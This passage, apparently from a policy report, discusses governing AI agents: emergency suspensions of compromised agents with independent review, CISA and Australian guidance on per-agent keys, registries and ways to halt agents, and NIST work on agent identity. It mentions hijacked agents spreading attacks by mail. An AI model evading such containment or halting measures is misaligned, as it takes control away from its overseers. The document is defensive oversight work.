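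The company running the agents could be allowed to make large suspensions on its own for a short period, such as 24 hours, after which a suspension would end unless an independent reviewer agreed to extend it. This would be better than requiring an outside body's approval first, because an outbreak among agents that answer mail immediately could spread within hours, as Code Red did. Users should get a specific reason for the suspension, a way to reach a person who can correct an error, and a copy of their data while they wait.

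### Official guidance

Governments have begun to publish advice on agents, mostly for organizations. On May 1, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance that recommends giving each agent its own identity with its own cryptographic keys. If ten agents share one key, revoking it to cut off a hijacked agent also cuts off the other nine.

The agencies also recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent that isn't on it. They tell organizations to write and test a plan for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued further advice calling for ways to interrupt or halt agents.

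The joint guidance is much more cautious than the consumer market. Under the guidance, organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, whereas Meta's Muse can have access to its user's inbox and wallet. The guidance is written for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and is of little use to someone who runs an agent at home without security staff to keep a registry or rehearse a recovery.

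NIST is working on agents' identities separately from its token guidelines. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. If the project goes ahead, NIST's cybersecurity center plans to build working examples with commercial products and publish a practical guide, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

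The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes submissions to NIST from Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others that called for distinct identities for agents, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Respondents broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but don't fully cover agents. Some of these companies sell identity or security products and would benefit if these measures became standard, but the Drift theft supports their case for fast revocation.

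The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November 10 conference session on NIST's next steps (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).
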